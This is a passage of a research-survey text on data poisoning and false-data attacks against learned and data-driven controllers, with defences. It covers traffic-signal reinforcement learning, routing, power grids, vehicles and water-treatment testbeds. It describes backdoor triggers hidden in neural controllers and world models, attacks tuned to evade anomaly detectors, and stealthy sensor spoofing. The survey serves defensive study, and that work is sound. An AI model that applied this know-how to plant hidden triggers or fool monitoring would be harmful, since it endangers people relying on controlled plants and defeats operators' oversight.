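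Now suppose somebody changes the 14 in the tank's record to 12. The controller then predicts that each unit of pumping raises the level by 1 cm instead of 2 cm. To raise the level by 4 cm, it orders 4 units, and the real level rises by 8 cm. If the pump can also drain the tank, the next correction leaves the level 4 cm too low, and the level never settles.

An engineer who fitted a model would have had a chance to notice the falsification, because the model would contain the figure of 1 cm per unit, which anyone who knows the tank's floor area could check. Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, describe modelling as a natural point for validating data and finding anomalies. Direct methods skip this step but don't make the check impossible. In the setting the paper studies, only one linear model fits the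 records, so an engineer could compute it just to inspect it.

Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues (2026) prove in *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* that a consistency check can miss altered records if the engineer has little prior knowledge of the plant.

### What partly protected records cannot establish

Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026), in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, assume a noise-free linear plant whose operator stores the commands and each sensor's readings separately. The operator protects the commands and some of the sensor records. An adversary with complete knowledge of the plant can change the other records in any way. The operator knows which records are protected, but doesn't know how the plant works or whether anyone has changed the rest. Live measurements are clean. Shinohara and colleagues concede that an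 adversary with complete knowledge is unrealistic, but assume one to analyse the worst case.

They first prove that no test of the stored records can reliably tell whether someone has tampered with them. A record in which each unit of pumping raises the level by 1 cm could come from the tank above, with altered readings, or from a tank with twice the floor area, with honest ones. The two files are identical, so any test must give the same result on both. Clumsy tampering may still be obvious, for instance if the readings jump in a way that no linear plant could produce, but passing a test never rules out tampering.

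The next result concerns the value of unprotected records for a worst-case guarantee, which turns out to be nil. Suppose the record of the tank's level is protected, but the record of the pressure at its foot isn't. In the stored data, the pressure rises by 1 unit for every 10 cm of water. A plant in which it rises by 5 units also fits the protected level record, and it fits the pressure record too if an adversary altered the pressures. The operator can't exclude this, because the adversary may make any alteration. Therefore

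Σ(D) = Σ_S(D_S),

where Σ(D) is the set of plants that could have produced the complete file D, allowing for tampering, and Σ_S(D_S) is the set of plants that fit the protected part. The unprotected records don't eliminate a single candidate. A designer who wants the best guaranteed performance across all the remaining candidates can do no better than ignore them.

This result concerns guarantees, not typical performance. A controller that uses the unprotected records may well work better if nobody has tampered with them. The result also assumes that the adversary can change those records in any way. If the operator could show that no stored pressure was off by more than, say, 10%, the records would be informative again.

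Shinohara and colleagues also prove that the stored file alone is not enough to certify a hard limit on an unprotected output. Suppose the pressure must never exceed 3 units. At a level of 10 cm, the pressure would be 1 unit in the plant that the complete file suggests, but 5 units in another plant that fits the protected records equally well. The second plant would exceed the limit from the start. The real plant may be safe, but no design method that uses only the file can guarantee it.

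They conclude that operators should put every output with a hard safety limit in protected storage. At the invented container terminal, this would include the trucks' positions if the planner has to keep trucks away from moving loads. Protected storage would not be enough for these positions, however, because they come from satellite receivers and could already be false when they are stored.

### Why more sensors don't help

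When engineers know how a plant is built, they can use spare sensors to detect one whose readings have been falsified, as with the flow meters in the previous section. The operator in this setting doesn't have that knowledge, and the controller has to learn from the records what each sensor measures and on what scale.

Suppose the tank has three pressure sensors. In the stored data, two readings rise by 1 unit for every 10 cm of water and the third rises by 2. An engineer who knows that the sensors are identical and sit side by side can conclude that at least one record is wrong, and that it is the third if at most one is wrong. Without that knowledge, the engineer can't rule out that the third sensor has a different scale. Adding more sensors would not help, because each would have its own unknown scale. Shinohara and colleagues point out that the problem remains even if the operator knows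 the maximum number of records that the adversary altered.

A reliable data sheet or plant drawing may therefore be more useful here than extra sensors. If the engineer knows that the tank holds water, they can calculate the pressure from the depth alone and spot a false pressure record.

### A remedy in two phases

Shinohara and colleagues propose a remedy, Secure DeePC, that begins by ignoring the unprotected records. The controller runs DeePC on the protected records, with targets and limits only for the protected outputs. It adds a small random signal to every command and tightens the limits on its planned commands so that the planned command plus the signal stays within bounds. The signal resembles the watermark in the previous section, but its purpose here is to make the live data varied enough to learn from.

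Meanwhile, the controller collects live measurements of all the outputs. Once they are varied enough, it works out how the unprotected outputs depend on the protected ones. In the tank, it would find by how much the pressure really rises with the level. In general, it computes a matrix F for which

y_U(k) = F ζ(k).

Here y_U(k) denotes the unprotected output readings at step k, and ζ(k) lists the commands and protected readings from the T_p steps before it. The controller then applies F to the old protected records, which gives the readings that the unprotected sensors must have produced. Only the readings from the first T_p steps can't be rebuilt. If a stored reading differs from the rebuilt one, someone altered it. This doesn't contradict the earlier impossibility result, because the live measurements are evidence from outside the file.

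With the rebuilt records, the controller switches to full DeePC and applies targets and limits to every output. Shinohara and colleagues prove that it then performs as well as predictive control with an exact model, provided that some plan meets all the limits at the switch and at every later step.

Rebuilding requires the protected outputs to make the system observable, meaning that a sequence of commands and protected readings determines its whole state. An operator with clean records can use them to choose which outputs to protect so that this holds. An operator who doubts the records may not have a clean set, and would need to know something about the plant's structure instead.

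The live measurements must also be clean. This is a strong assumption at a site that stores its live readings for later training, since one intruder might reach both the readings and the stored records. Noise also generally prevents the controller from recovering F exactly. Shinohara and colleagues leave noisy plants, and adversaries who falsify both records and live data, to future work.

Old records are useful even when live data are clean. The protected ones allow the controller to run while it collects new data, and rebuilding the rest takes less live data than replacing everything. With the settings of the simulation described below, rebuilding needs at least 39 samples, while a completely new set of records for full DeePC would need at least 67. For a controller that acts every five minutes, collecting those samples would take about three and a quarter hours rather than five and a half.

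Shinohara and colleagues simulated a pendulum balancing upright on a cart, using a linear model. Sensors measured the cart's position, the pendulum's angle and the cart's speed over 120 recorded steps. Only the speed record was unprotected, and they falsified it. They then ran each of three controllers 20 times from random starting positions:

| Controller | Records used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DeePC | All, including the false speeds | Diverged in every trial |
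| DeePC on protected records | Position and angle | Followed its targets well but broke the speed limit |
| Secure DeePC | Position and angle, then rebuilt speeds as well | Broke the speed limit slightly at first, then kept to all limits |

The brief violation at the start occurs because the controller is designed to ignore the speed limit until it has rebuilt the speed record. The violation was small for this pendulum, but the theorem doesn't limit its size. A plant that can't tolerate any violation would need a separate safeguard during the first phase.

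### One trusted stretch of data

An operator who can't protect any record permanently may still have some clean data, because an intruder can lose access for a while, for example during maintenance or a software update. Shinohara, Johansson and Sandberg (2025), in *Detection and Identification of Sensor Attacks Using Partially Attack-Free Data*, examine how an operator can use data from one such interval to detect and identify attacks on sensors. They again assume a noise-free linear plant that the operator has no model of, and the operator adds a small random signal to the commands.

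If the records contain one sufficiently long, unbroken stretch of clean data, the operator can detect tampering in the rest and identify which sensors were involved. This holds even if the adversary altered every sensor outside that stretch. The operator doesn't need to know when the clean stretch began or ended.

The method works because commands and readings from a linear plant obey fixed relations. The random signal varies the plant's behavior enough for the data to reveal these relations. An adversary who can alter the whole file can make it fit a plant that doesn't exist. But if part of the file is unaltered, that part fits only the real plant, and altered readings elsewhere will be inconsistent with it.

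The weak point is the operator's assumption that a clean stretch exists. Shinohara and colleagues acknowledge that this is generally difficult to know, and suggest collecting a lot of data to make a clean stretch more likely. An operator could also create one deliberately by checking every instrument by hand, running the plant with varied commands and keeping the results offline. Those data could then serve the same purpose as the live measurements in Secure DeePC. The operator would have to renew them from time to time, because data recorded before a pump was replaced no longer describe the plant accurately.

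For many sites this may be more realistic than permanent protection. The terminal could, for example, compare ships' broadcasts with shore radar for a week and store the result. The theorem doesn't cover a port with ships and trucks, though, so the benefit there is plausible but unproven.

### Records that defeat every design method

Digge and colleagues prove that, for one class of controllers, an adversary can alter the training records so that every controller that would stabilise the plant according to those records destabilises the real one. Using a cautious design method does not prevent this. The adversary needs to know what the original records contain, but not how the plant works or which design method the engineer will use.

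The proof assumes that the plant is linear, that sensors measure its entire state, and that the recorded commands varied enough. The adversary can alter all the recorded states but leaves the recorded commands unchanged. The engineer then chooses a linear feedback rule u = Kx that stabilises the plant implied by the altered records. That plant is so different from the real one that no rule of this kind can stabilise both. Comparing design methods, or choosing the most conservative one, therefore gives no protection.

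The altered records can also form a consistent history of the imaginary plant, so a test of internal consistency won't detect them. Digge and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated chemical reactor with 15 recorded steps. The design software reported a stable controller, but the reactor's state grew exponentially. The attack also worked with moderate measurement noise, although more noise required larger alterations.

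Within a few steps, the false states in this example were far from the true ones, and the gap grew exponentially. The engineer wouldn't have the true values for comparison, but someone who had watched the experiment might remember that the reactor never got so hot. Digge and colleagues also prove that if alterations of this kind are below a certain size, at least some of the controllers that look stable according to the falsified data also stabilise the real plant. They suggest that more targeted alterations might be smaller, but leave this to future work.

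For a defender, the proof's most important assumption is that the adversary can alter every state record. The proof doesn't apply if some of those records are protected. The instability is easy to see once the controller is running, so a short supervised trial, with a fallback that can take over in time, should reveal it.

Trials are less useful for catching a controller that fails only under particular conditions. In *BADControl*, Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues altered the data that designers use to tune two standard types of vehicle controller, one of which has only three adjustable numbers. The controllers behaved normally until a particular disturbance occurred on the road. The car under cruise control then crashed in every test, and in a separate lane-keeping test, 62% of the car ended up in the opposing lane. Neither happened with controllers tuned on clean data. An established tool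 that searches for dangerous driving situations found only one crash in 30 trials.

Burbano and colleagues also propose a defence that doesn't require finding the false data. While tuning the controller, the designer limits how strongly it may amplify a disturbance, and requires this limit to hold for every altered version of the records under consideration. A theorem reduces this requirement, which covers infinitely many versions, to one problem that a computer can solve. In several simulations with this defence, the attacker could no longer cause a crash.

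### From linear plants to neural controllers

The impossibility results on partly protected records assume a linear plant but not a linear controller. Shinohara and colleagues allow any procedure that turns records into a controller, including neural network training. The argument about worst-case guarantees doesn't appear to need a linear plant either. Any plant that fits the protected records remains possible, because tampering could explain every mismatch in the unprotected ones. Allowing nonlinear plants only adds more possibilities.

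If this is right, it applies to policies trained offline, such as the cooling controller of Zhan and colleagues in the first section. Unprotected temperature records may improve the policy's ordinary performance, but they can't support a guarantee that holds against arbitrary tampering.

The remedies are harder to transfer, because both Secure DeePC and the detection method based on a clean stretch of data need a fixed linear relation between commands and readings. In a nonlinear plant, that relation may change with the operating conditions. A week of trusted data from a mild spring might then be little help in predicting readings during a heatwave.

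The result of Digge and colleagues doesn't transfer directly either, because a neural policy isn't a linear feedback rule. Their proof also requires the controller to stabilise the plant described by the altered records, which reinforcement learning usually doesn't guarantee. It is therefore unclear whether an adversary could guarantee that every neural policy trained on a given file fails, though it is easier to make one particular policy fail.

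*Stop-and-Go*, which Burbano and colleagues cite, showed that a learned traffic controller can appear benign and still cause congestion when someone triggers a hidden fault. *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have studied such faults mostly in classifiers, and much less in neural controllers. A triggered fault in a controller sends a wrong command to a machine, rather than producing a wrong label as it would in a classifier.

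Clean training records may not protect a controller if another component is compromised. *When the World Lies* (2026) reports experiments with tampered world models, which are neural networks that predict how a process will respond to an action. Controllers that relied on such a model learned the attacker's chosen behaviour even though their own data were clean. On most tasks they performed close to normal until the attacker's trigger appeared, well enough to pass standard checks, although this varied between the simulated machines. An operator who downloads a ready-made model would therefore have to trust its supplier's records as well as the site's own.

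## Simulation experiments on learned controllers

Most proofs about false data assume that the controlled system is linear, but congested traffic and power grids are not. Researchers therefore study neural controllers in these settings largely through simulation. They train a controller in a simulator, let an adversary alter some of the data it receives, and measure the effect on the simulated process. The simulator keeps the true state separate from the reported one, so researchers can measure the harm exactly. They can also simulate the same morning's traffic with and without the attack.

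### Traffic signals

*A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) simulated a real four-way junction in Cologne with the traffic simulator SUMO. Every 10 seconds, a controller trained by reinforcement learning chose which lanes got a green light. Its only inputs were the queue length in each of eight lanes and the waiting time of the first vehicle in each lane, compiled from radio messages sent by vehicles.

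The adversary was a single sender on one of the four approaches. It could add phantom vehicles to the two queues on its own approach, but it could not erase real vehicles or change reports from elsewhere. It saw only the traffic on its own approach and the current phase of the lights. It used these observations to train a rough imitation of the controller, which helped it decide how to falsify its reports.

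With up to 10 phantom vehicles per lane, the average wait at the junction rose from 5.3 to 15.4 seconds. The whole increase was on the three approaches not used by the adversary, where the wait rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds. On the adversary's approach, it fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds because the controller gave that approach a green light 66% of the time instead of 46%. A driver who only wanted a faster trip would therefore cause much the same disruption as someone intent on causing it.

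The imitation turned out to be unnecessary:

| Sender | Average wait, up to 10 phantom vehicles per lane | Average wait, up to 20 per lane |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.3 s | 5.3 s |
| Exaggerates by random amounts | 9.8 s | 16.2 s |
| Sees its own approach and imitates the controller | 15.4 s | 27.2 s |
| Sees all approaches and imitates the controller | 16.7 s | 26.7 s |
| Knows nothing and always exaggerates to the limit | 17.5 s | 28.4 s |

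Phantom vehicles can only push the controller towards giving their approach more green time, so a clever adversary has little to work out. The imitation did let the sender falsify reports at 77% of decisions instead of all of them, and choose between causing general delay and shortening its own wait.

Earlier studies assumed a much more powerful adversary. Of the seven that Saleh and colleagues compare, one let the adversary read the controller's internal weights, another let it alter the reward signal, and several required many vehicles or false identities acting together. All seven needed information from beyond a single approach. To measure how much such access helps, Saleh and colleagues also tested an adversary that knew the weights. When it could only add phantom vehicles on its own approach, up to 10 per lane, the average wait was 17.0 seconds, against 16.4 for the imitation in the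 same comparison. When it could change any input in either direction, the wait was 56.4 seconds.

Knowledge of the controller therefore made almost no difference to the added delay, while control over additional inputs more than quadrupled it. Results from full-access studies may greatly overstate what one roadside sender could do. A defender would gain little here from keeping the controller's design secret and much more from securing the reports.

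The learned controller compares better with a conventional one than the headline result suggests. Fixed signal timings, which use no data and so cannot be affected by false reports, gave an average wait of 38.9 seconds at this junction. The learned controller still did better than this with 20 phantom vehicles in each lane, and did worse only against the unrealistic adversary with access to every input. A conventional controller that responds to detected traffic would be a fairer comparison, but it would also be exposed if it read the same radio reports.

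The detailed results come from one junction and one trained controller, which was among the more susceptible. Across five other controllers trained the same way, 10 phantom vehicles per lane raised the average wait from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds. The attack also worked with 20% more or less traffic, and did the most relative damage when traffic was light.

Saleh and colleagues did not test any defences, but they suggest checking reports against each other and against physical limits on how fast a queue can grow. A queue that stays full however long its light is green should be fairly easy to spot, although an adversary who knew about the check could adapt. It is uncertain whether one sender would be enough for the attack in practice, because that depends on whether a single unit reports for the whole approach. Saleh and colleagues do not claim that one authenticated vehicle could pass for 10.

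### Hardware faults

*Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (Slooff, Etim et al., 2026) describes an attack on a traffic-light controller that ran on a real microcontroller connected to a SUMO simulation of a junction. Briefly disturbing the chip's power supply corrupted one stored number. Accumulated waiting time rose from about 133 to 19,500 seconds, a roughly 148-fold increase, and did not recover during the remaining 100 simulated episodes.

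This controller keeps a table of 512 Q-values, one for each combination of queue state and signal phase, and keeps learning while it runs. After each action it updates the table by the rule

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′)),

where α is the learning rate, here 0.1, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. An ordinary error in Q(s, a) shrinks by a tenth at every update of that entry, so after 22 updates less than a tenth of it is left. The corrupted number, however, was infinity, and nine tenths of infinity is still infinity. The maximum in the formula then copies it into the entries for states that lead there. About 20 entries became infinite, and they were the ones the jammed junction kept returning to.

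The queue reports were accurate, and the attacker needed physical access to the device. The experiment also used a timing signal that an unmodified controller would not provide. The figure of 148 cannot be compared with the fivefold increase that Saleh and colleagues measured, because the controllers and the measures of waiting differ.

The two attacks also need different defences. Slooff and colleagues tested triple redundancy, in which the device keeps three copies of the table and takes a majority vote. In 200 attempts, the vote corrected all 72 faults that corrupted the table, and the other 128 attempts halted the device. An attacker could therefore still stop the controller, but an operator would notice a halt. Triple redundancy would not help against a phantom queue, because all three copies would learn from the same false report. Authenticated reports would not have prevented the power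 disturbance. A check that rejects infinite values would be a simple defence against this fault, though Slooff and colleagues did not test one.

When the controller had stopped learning and only read from its table, attempts to force a wrong signal phase almost always crashed the device instead. A momentary fault could do lasting damage only if the controller was still learning.

### Routing

Navigation services use data from drivers' phones to estimate travel times and steer vehicles around congestion. A demonstration with a cart full of phones showed that someone can falsify these data without any access to the service. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka, 2026) simulates such an attack and trains a detector to catch it.

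Vehicles follow a fixed routing rule. At each junction, they usually take the road that gives the shortest trip according to the reported travel times. Only the adversary and the detector are learned. The adversary observes every vehicle and can inflate the reported travel time on any road. The detector receives only recent reported travel times and decides at each step whether to raise an alarm. A correct alarm ends the falsification, and a false alarm carries a fixed penalty.

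A detector trained on past attacks may miss one designed to get around it. Eghtesad and colleagues therefore trained the two in turn, each against a mixture of the opponent's strategies so far. The aim was a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies a* and d* from which neither side gains by deviating:

T(a, d*) ≤ T(a*, d*) ≤ T(a*, d).

Here T is total travel time plus a penalty for false alarms, a is any other attack, and d is any other detector. The left-hand inequality is the useful one for an operator because it means that with detector d*, no attack, even an untried one, can cause more delay than a*. Neural networks find only approximately best responses, so in practice this limit is found by experiment and isn't guaranteed.

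The experiments used three road networks, the largest based on Sioux Falls in South Dakota, with 24 junctions and 76 road segments. The proposed detector did 4%, 34% and 14% better than the best alternative in the three networks. It also worked against simpler attacks it was not trained on. It is less clear how much delay remained, because the results section states that the detector limits deviations in travel time "by" 35%, 24% and 38%, whereas the conclusion says "to" 34%. The first wording suggests that the detector reduced the deviation by about a third, and the second suggests that travel times stayed a third above normal.

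False alarms may be a bigger problem on real roads than in these simulations. The number of vehicles making each trip varied by only ±0.05%, so normal days were almost identical. Eghtesad and colleagues argue that the penalty for false alarms would train the detector to ignore jams caused by accidents or public events, but the simulations barely test this because their traffic varies so little.

The results have a plausible counterpart at the invented container terminal, although neither this simulator nor the Cologne one models a port or warehouse. A haulier can book collections it does not intend to make, much as the roadside sender adds phantom vehicles, but it cannot delete other firms' bookings. If the planner assigns cranes according to booked demand, false bookings could draw cranes away from trucks that are waiting. Requiring deposits or capping each firm's bookings might limit the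 damage. This is an inference from traffic experiments, and a yard has constraints that a road junction lacks.

### Power grids

Learned controllers for power grids are often trained to relieve congestion, for example by switching connections at substations to reroute power when a line nears its limit. Many researchers test them in a simulator called Grid2Op, which can include an "opponent", though the opponent usually does not falsify data. In *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), it disconnects power lines at random to test whether the controller can cope with the outages. False data may instead give the controller wrong measurements of a grid that is working normally. A controller trained to survive outages may have learned nothing about recognizing false measurements.

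Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) address the second problem in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*. They alter the inputs a trained controller receives in Grid2Op, but not the simulated grid. They use three sources of disturbance. One produces missing or wrong measurements at random, as faulty equipment would. Another makes small changes to the measurements at every step so that the controller's best action looks less attractive. The third is itself trained by reinforcement learning to pick the moments when a change will do the most damage.

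Tjhay and colleagues' main contribution is a set of measures, because a single score can hide important differences. For example, a controller might change its recommendation often without harming the grid, or change it once and cause a blackout. The measures include lost reward, how often the action changes, how much the new action differs from the old one, how long the grid survives and how quickly performance recovers. Another measure, reward per action, shows whether false data lead to needless switching, which costs money even if nothing fails. All of these compare the controller with its own behaviour on clean data, so they do not show whether conventional automation would cope better.

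In the deliberate attacks with small changes, no measurement moves by more than 10%, a limit taken from earlier work which stated that the grid's own state estimation cannot detect changes up to that size. But size is a poor guide to detectability. In the three-meter water network, raising the first reading by 10%, from 10 to 11, gives a residual of about 0.58 and trips an alarm set at 0.5, whereas the larger change to two meters at once left the residual at zero. The 10% limit may therefore include attacks that an operator would catch and exclude some that an operator would miss.

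The system in this test advises a human dispatcher, who can reject its recommendation, ask for an explanation or look for another action. A wrong recommendation therefore does not necessarily lead to harm. Dispatchers might reject most of the wrong ones, or they might come to trust the system because it is usually right and accept them.

*Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey that includes experiments on a small test grid, confirms that learned controllers struggle in current adversarial settings. It also describes a significant gap between Grid2Op's test cases and real grids. The most commonly proposed defence is adversarial training, which exposes the controller to attacks while it learns. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) applies this idea to local networks with many small generators. Its controller restores the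 voltage by adjusting the settings of generators that the attacker has not compromised. The paper criticises earlier research for using attacks that lack strategic intent and don't exploit the grid's behaviour or the controller's weaknesses. A controller trained against random disturbances may appear robust but fail against an adversary that times its attacks deliberately.

Grid operators also plan with load forecasts, many of which use weather data from outside suppliers. A false temperature can distort such a forecast, and the plan based on it, even if no one tampers with a meter. The residual test does not protect against this because it compares readings of the present grid, and there are no readings yet of tomorrow's load.

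### Backdoors

A backdoor is behaviour that someone hides in a controller during training and that appears only when a particular pattern, called the trigger, occurs in its inputs. In reinforcement learning, an attacker can tamper with the training so that a harmful action earns a high reward whenever the trigger is present. This raises the learned value of that action in those situations. The controller still learns from unaltered rewards when the trigger is absent, so it behaves normally then.

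Describing a backdoor's success requires both the share of triggered trials in which the controller does what the attacker wants and how much performance it loses when the trigger is absent. In Burbano and colleagues' cruise-control tests, which used a simple tuned controller rather than reinforcement learning, the attack succeeded in 100% of triggered trials. That rate applies to one simulated system and one trigger, so it does not estimate how often an attack on another controller would succeed.

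Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a rare trigger. If the trigger occurs by chance with probability p at each decision, a trial of n decisions includes it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A controller that acts every 10 seconds makes about 60,000 decisions a week. If p is one in a million, a week-long trial has a 6% chance of including the trigger, and an attacker can lower that chance by choosing a rarer one.

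Protecting the live feeds may not help either. In Burbano and colleagues' experiment, the trigger was a real disturbance on the road, which accurate sensors would report. At the terminal, the trigger could be an unusual sequence of real truck arrivals. Protection has to cover the records, simulator and software the controller learned from, or a separate safeguard has to block the harmful action.

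### Learned adversaries and conventional controllers

Conventional controllers can also act on false data, and two recent studies use machine learning to attack them. *Baiting AI* (Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues, 2026) targets an industrial controller that mixes liquids from several tanks. Only the adversary and the intrusion-detection neural networks are learned. The researchers trained the adversary in a simulated copy of the plant before testing it on a physical rig.

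A delay attack doesn't change any readings or commands, but makes some of them arrive late. A level reading that was correct when the sensor sent it can be wrong by the time the controller acts on it. A digital signature on a delayed message would still be valid, so protecting a feed has to include protecting its timing.

A cautious version of the attack caused an average error of 3% in the quantities the plant was meant to hold at set values, and an aggressive version caused 9%. In separate trials used to tune the cautious version, the chosen setting cut throughput by about 4% and put the equipment through about 8% more operating cycles, which wears it out sooner.

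The detectors caught 84 to 99% of the attack when the adversary delayed messages at random. Against the trained, cautious adversary, they caught about 70% when it knew nothing about them, 28 to 37% when it had partial knowledge, and 0.1% or less when it had full knowledge. Even the 70% figure overstates how well the detectors worked, because about half of their alarms were false. Knowledge was valuable here, unlike at the Cologne junction, because the adversary had to avoid detection as well as cause harm.

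Training the detectors against the adversary improved their F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, by 9 to 14% in the test with an aggressive, uninformed adversary. Pasikhani and colleagues expect such delays to transfer best to batch processes like blending and dosing, where normal variation can hide them. In fast motion control, a delay of milliseconds may be noticeable. By this reasoning, the terminal's cranes would be a harder target than a waterworks' dosing pumps.

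ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems*, generated false signals for a single sensor in a simulated electric car. The sensor measures how far the car is from the middle of its lane, and a conventional controller steers by it. The adversary learned from recordings of normal driving, without a model of the car or access to the alarm. During a lane change at 20 km/h, the car strayed up to 2.51 metres and spent 3.37 seconds outside its corridor. The residual alarm sounded no more often than usual. Each false reading was only slightly off, but the errors in the estimated position added up.

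According to the paper's abstract, the attack evaded five intrusion detectors, but the detailed results are more mixed. Two detectors that monitored only the falsified signal caught 0.1% of the attack samples. The three that compared several signals caught 23 to 28%, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. As ud din and colleagues stress, these three still missed about three quarters of the samples, even though two of them had been trained on labelled examples of the attack. But an operator doesn't need to catch every sample, because a sudden jump in alarms from one sample in a hundred to about one in four is a strong warning, provided that someone monitors the rate and reacts within a few seconds.

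The adversary also depended on reading the car's other sensors. Without access to those readings, the largest error fell from 2.51 to 0.83 metres. Encrypting signals can therefore reduce the harm even if nobody is trying to falsify them.

In a further test on a real-time truck simulator connected to actual network hardware, the attack shifted the speed under cruise control by up to 7.7 km/h without exceeding the alarm threshold. An AI controller that relied on the same false speed reading could make the same mistake.

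### Access, operators and interlocks

Each simulation assumes that the adversary has a certain kind of access, and some kinds are harder to get than others. The Cologne attack needs a transmitter and, if the reports are authenticated, stolen credentials. The attack on the mixing plant needs access to the industrial network between the controller and its valves. Ud din and colleagues assume that the vehicle's network doesn't authenticate messages, and that the adversary can record normal operation unnoticed for a long time. The routing adversary sees every vehicle in the city. A simulation can measure the effects of such access, but it cannot estimate how many attackers have it.

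The simulations also leave out people who might grow suspicious. In a real city, a tripled average wait would show up in traffic statistics, and drivers stuck at a red light facing an empty road would probably complain. But staff could easily blame a 3% error in a mixing process on a worn valve. The more an attack resembles ordinary wear or bad luck, the harder it is to use a simulation without operators to estimate how long the attack would last.

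Interlocks are separate mechanisms that block dangerous actions whatever the controller commands. In the Cologne simulation, the controller can choose only among signal phases without conflicting movements, so false reports can delay traffic but cannot cause conflicting movements to get green lights at the same time. A limit on how long any approach may stay red would also cap the delay. In the car simulation, an alert driver or a safety system with an independent lane sensor might have intervened before the car strayed 2.51 metres. The simulation does not model the equipment and reactions that determine whether they would act in time.

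Such omissions tend to make the simulated harm too large, but others make it too small. The simulation of the Cologne junction leaves out neighbouring junctions, so it cannot show queues backing up far enough to block them.

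## Experiments on physical testbeds

A physical testbed is a small working plant that researchers can attack without endangering anyone. In a simulation, sensor readings come from equations, usually with simple random noise added. In a real plant, sensors drift, valves stick, and normal operation varies slightly from week to week. Software that detects attacks well in a simulator may flag these changes as attacks.

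### The Secure Water Treatment plant

The Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) in Singapore is one of the most widely used. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) describes its six stages, which purify about five gallons (19 litres) of water a minute. The first stage takes in raw water, the second adds chemicals, and the third filters the water through fine membranes. The fourth removes chlorine, the fifth purifies the water by reverse osmosis, and the sixth distributes it and washes the filters. PLCs read level, pressure and water-quality sensors and operate pumps and motorised valves. They connect to this equipment over one network and to each other over another.

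The best-known SWaT recording dates from 2015 and covers seven days of normal operation followed by four days with attacks. According to *SRLR* (2025), it provides 495,000 samples for training and 449,919 for testing, each with values from 51 sensors and actuators. About 12% of the test samples were recorded during attacks. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) counts 41 attacks, ranging from subtle changes to aggressive manipulation of the actuators. *PhaseNet++* (2026) counts 36 physical attacks, probably because the other five had no physical effect.

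*Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) describes two similar testbeds. WADI is a water distribution network with booster pumps, elevated reservoirs and 127 monitored channels. HAI combines a boiler, a steam turbine and water treatment with a simulation of thermal power generation that runs in a loop with the real hardware.

SWaT's PLCs follow rules that engineers wrote. Researchers can therefore use its data to test how well software detects an attack, but not how a learned controller would respond to one. Most researchers also work only with the published recordings, in which the attacks cannot adapt to a new detector.

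### How learned detectors work

A learned anomaly detector is a model trained on data from normal operation. It predicts the next readings or reconstructs the current ones, and raises an alarm when the gap between these values and the real readings is large. This gap is a residual, as in the residual test for power grids, but the model is learned from data instead of based on known physics.

A large residual on one sensor may be normal on another, so the detector has to put them on a common scale. One standard score is

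e = ½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ),

where r is the vector of residuals at one moment, μ is their average during normal operation, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much they normally vary and how they vary together. For a single sensor with an average residual of zero and a standard deviation of σ, the score is ½(r/σ)². If a level sensor's residuals typically vary by 1 mm, a gap of 5 mm scores 12.5. For a sensor whose residuals typically vary by 5 mm, the same gap scores only 0.5.

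In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) applied this score to the saved residuals of five detectors on the three testbeds. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen moment during an attack scores higher than a randomly chosen normal moment. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | How it models normal operation | SWaT | WADI | HAI |
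|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | Predicts readings from a learned graph of related sensors | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| FuSAGNet | Uses learned graphs to reconstruct and forecast readings | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| TranAD | Reconstructs readings with a transformer, a type of neural network | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| NSIBF | Combines a neural model of the process with a statistical filter | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
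| GeCo | Derives process models automatically from normal operation | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.87 |

All five detectors do well on HAI, but three perform close to chance on WADI. The ranking also depends on the measure. On HAI, TranAD has the highest AUC, but FuSAGNet has the highest average precision, which reflects how many of the highest-scoring moments are real attacks.

### When normal operation changes

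AUC only measures how well a detector ranks moments, but a detector also needs a threshold to raise alarms. Shi and colleagues set each threshold so that 1% of the normal training data exceeded it. On SWaT's test data, GeCo flagged 1.3% of the moments when the plant was not under attack, while the other four detectors each flagged 78 to 80%. The plant's normal behaviour, as those four models measured it, had shifted from the training data. The analysis does not identify the physical cause.

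One remedy is to keep adjusting the threshold to recent scores. This cut the NSIBF detector's false alarms from about 80% of normal moments to 3.3%, and it still caught 71% of attack moments. The remedy worked less well for GDN, which still flagged 10.4% of normal moments and caught only 16.4% of attack moments.

Another remedy is to update μ and Σ from the last few hours of operation. This raised the AUC of the three weakest detectors on WADI by 0.20 to 0.34. But one attack on SWaT lasted ten hours, long enough for the updates to include it in the detector's model of normal operation. Pausing updates while alarms were frequent did not always prevent this, and GeCo's AUC on SWaT still fell by 0.37.

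Updating only the detectors whose scores stayed high for most of the recording worked best, with an average AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.75 without updates and 0.76 when all detectors were updated. However, Shi and colleagues chose these detectors after examining the whole recording, which an operator cannot do during an attack. The rule also transferred poorly to recordings of short batch processes, where only 5 of the 17 updates it selected helped.

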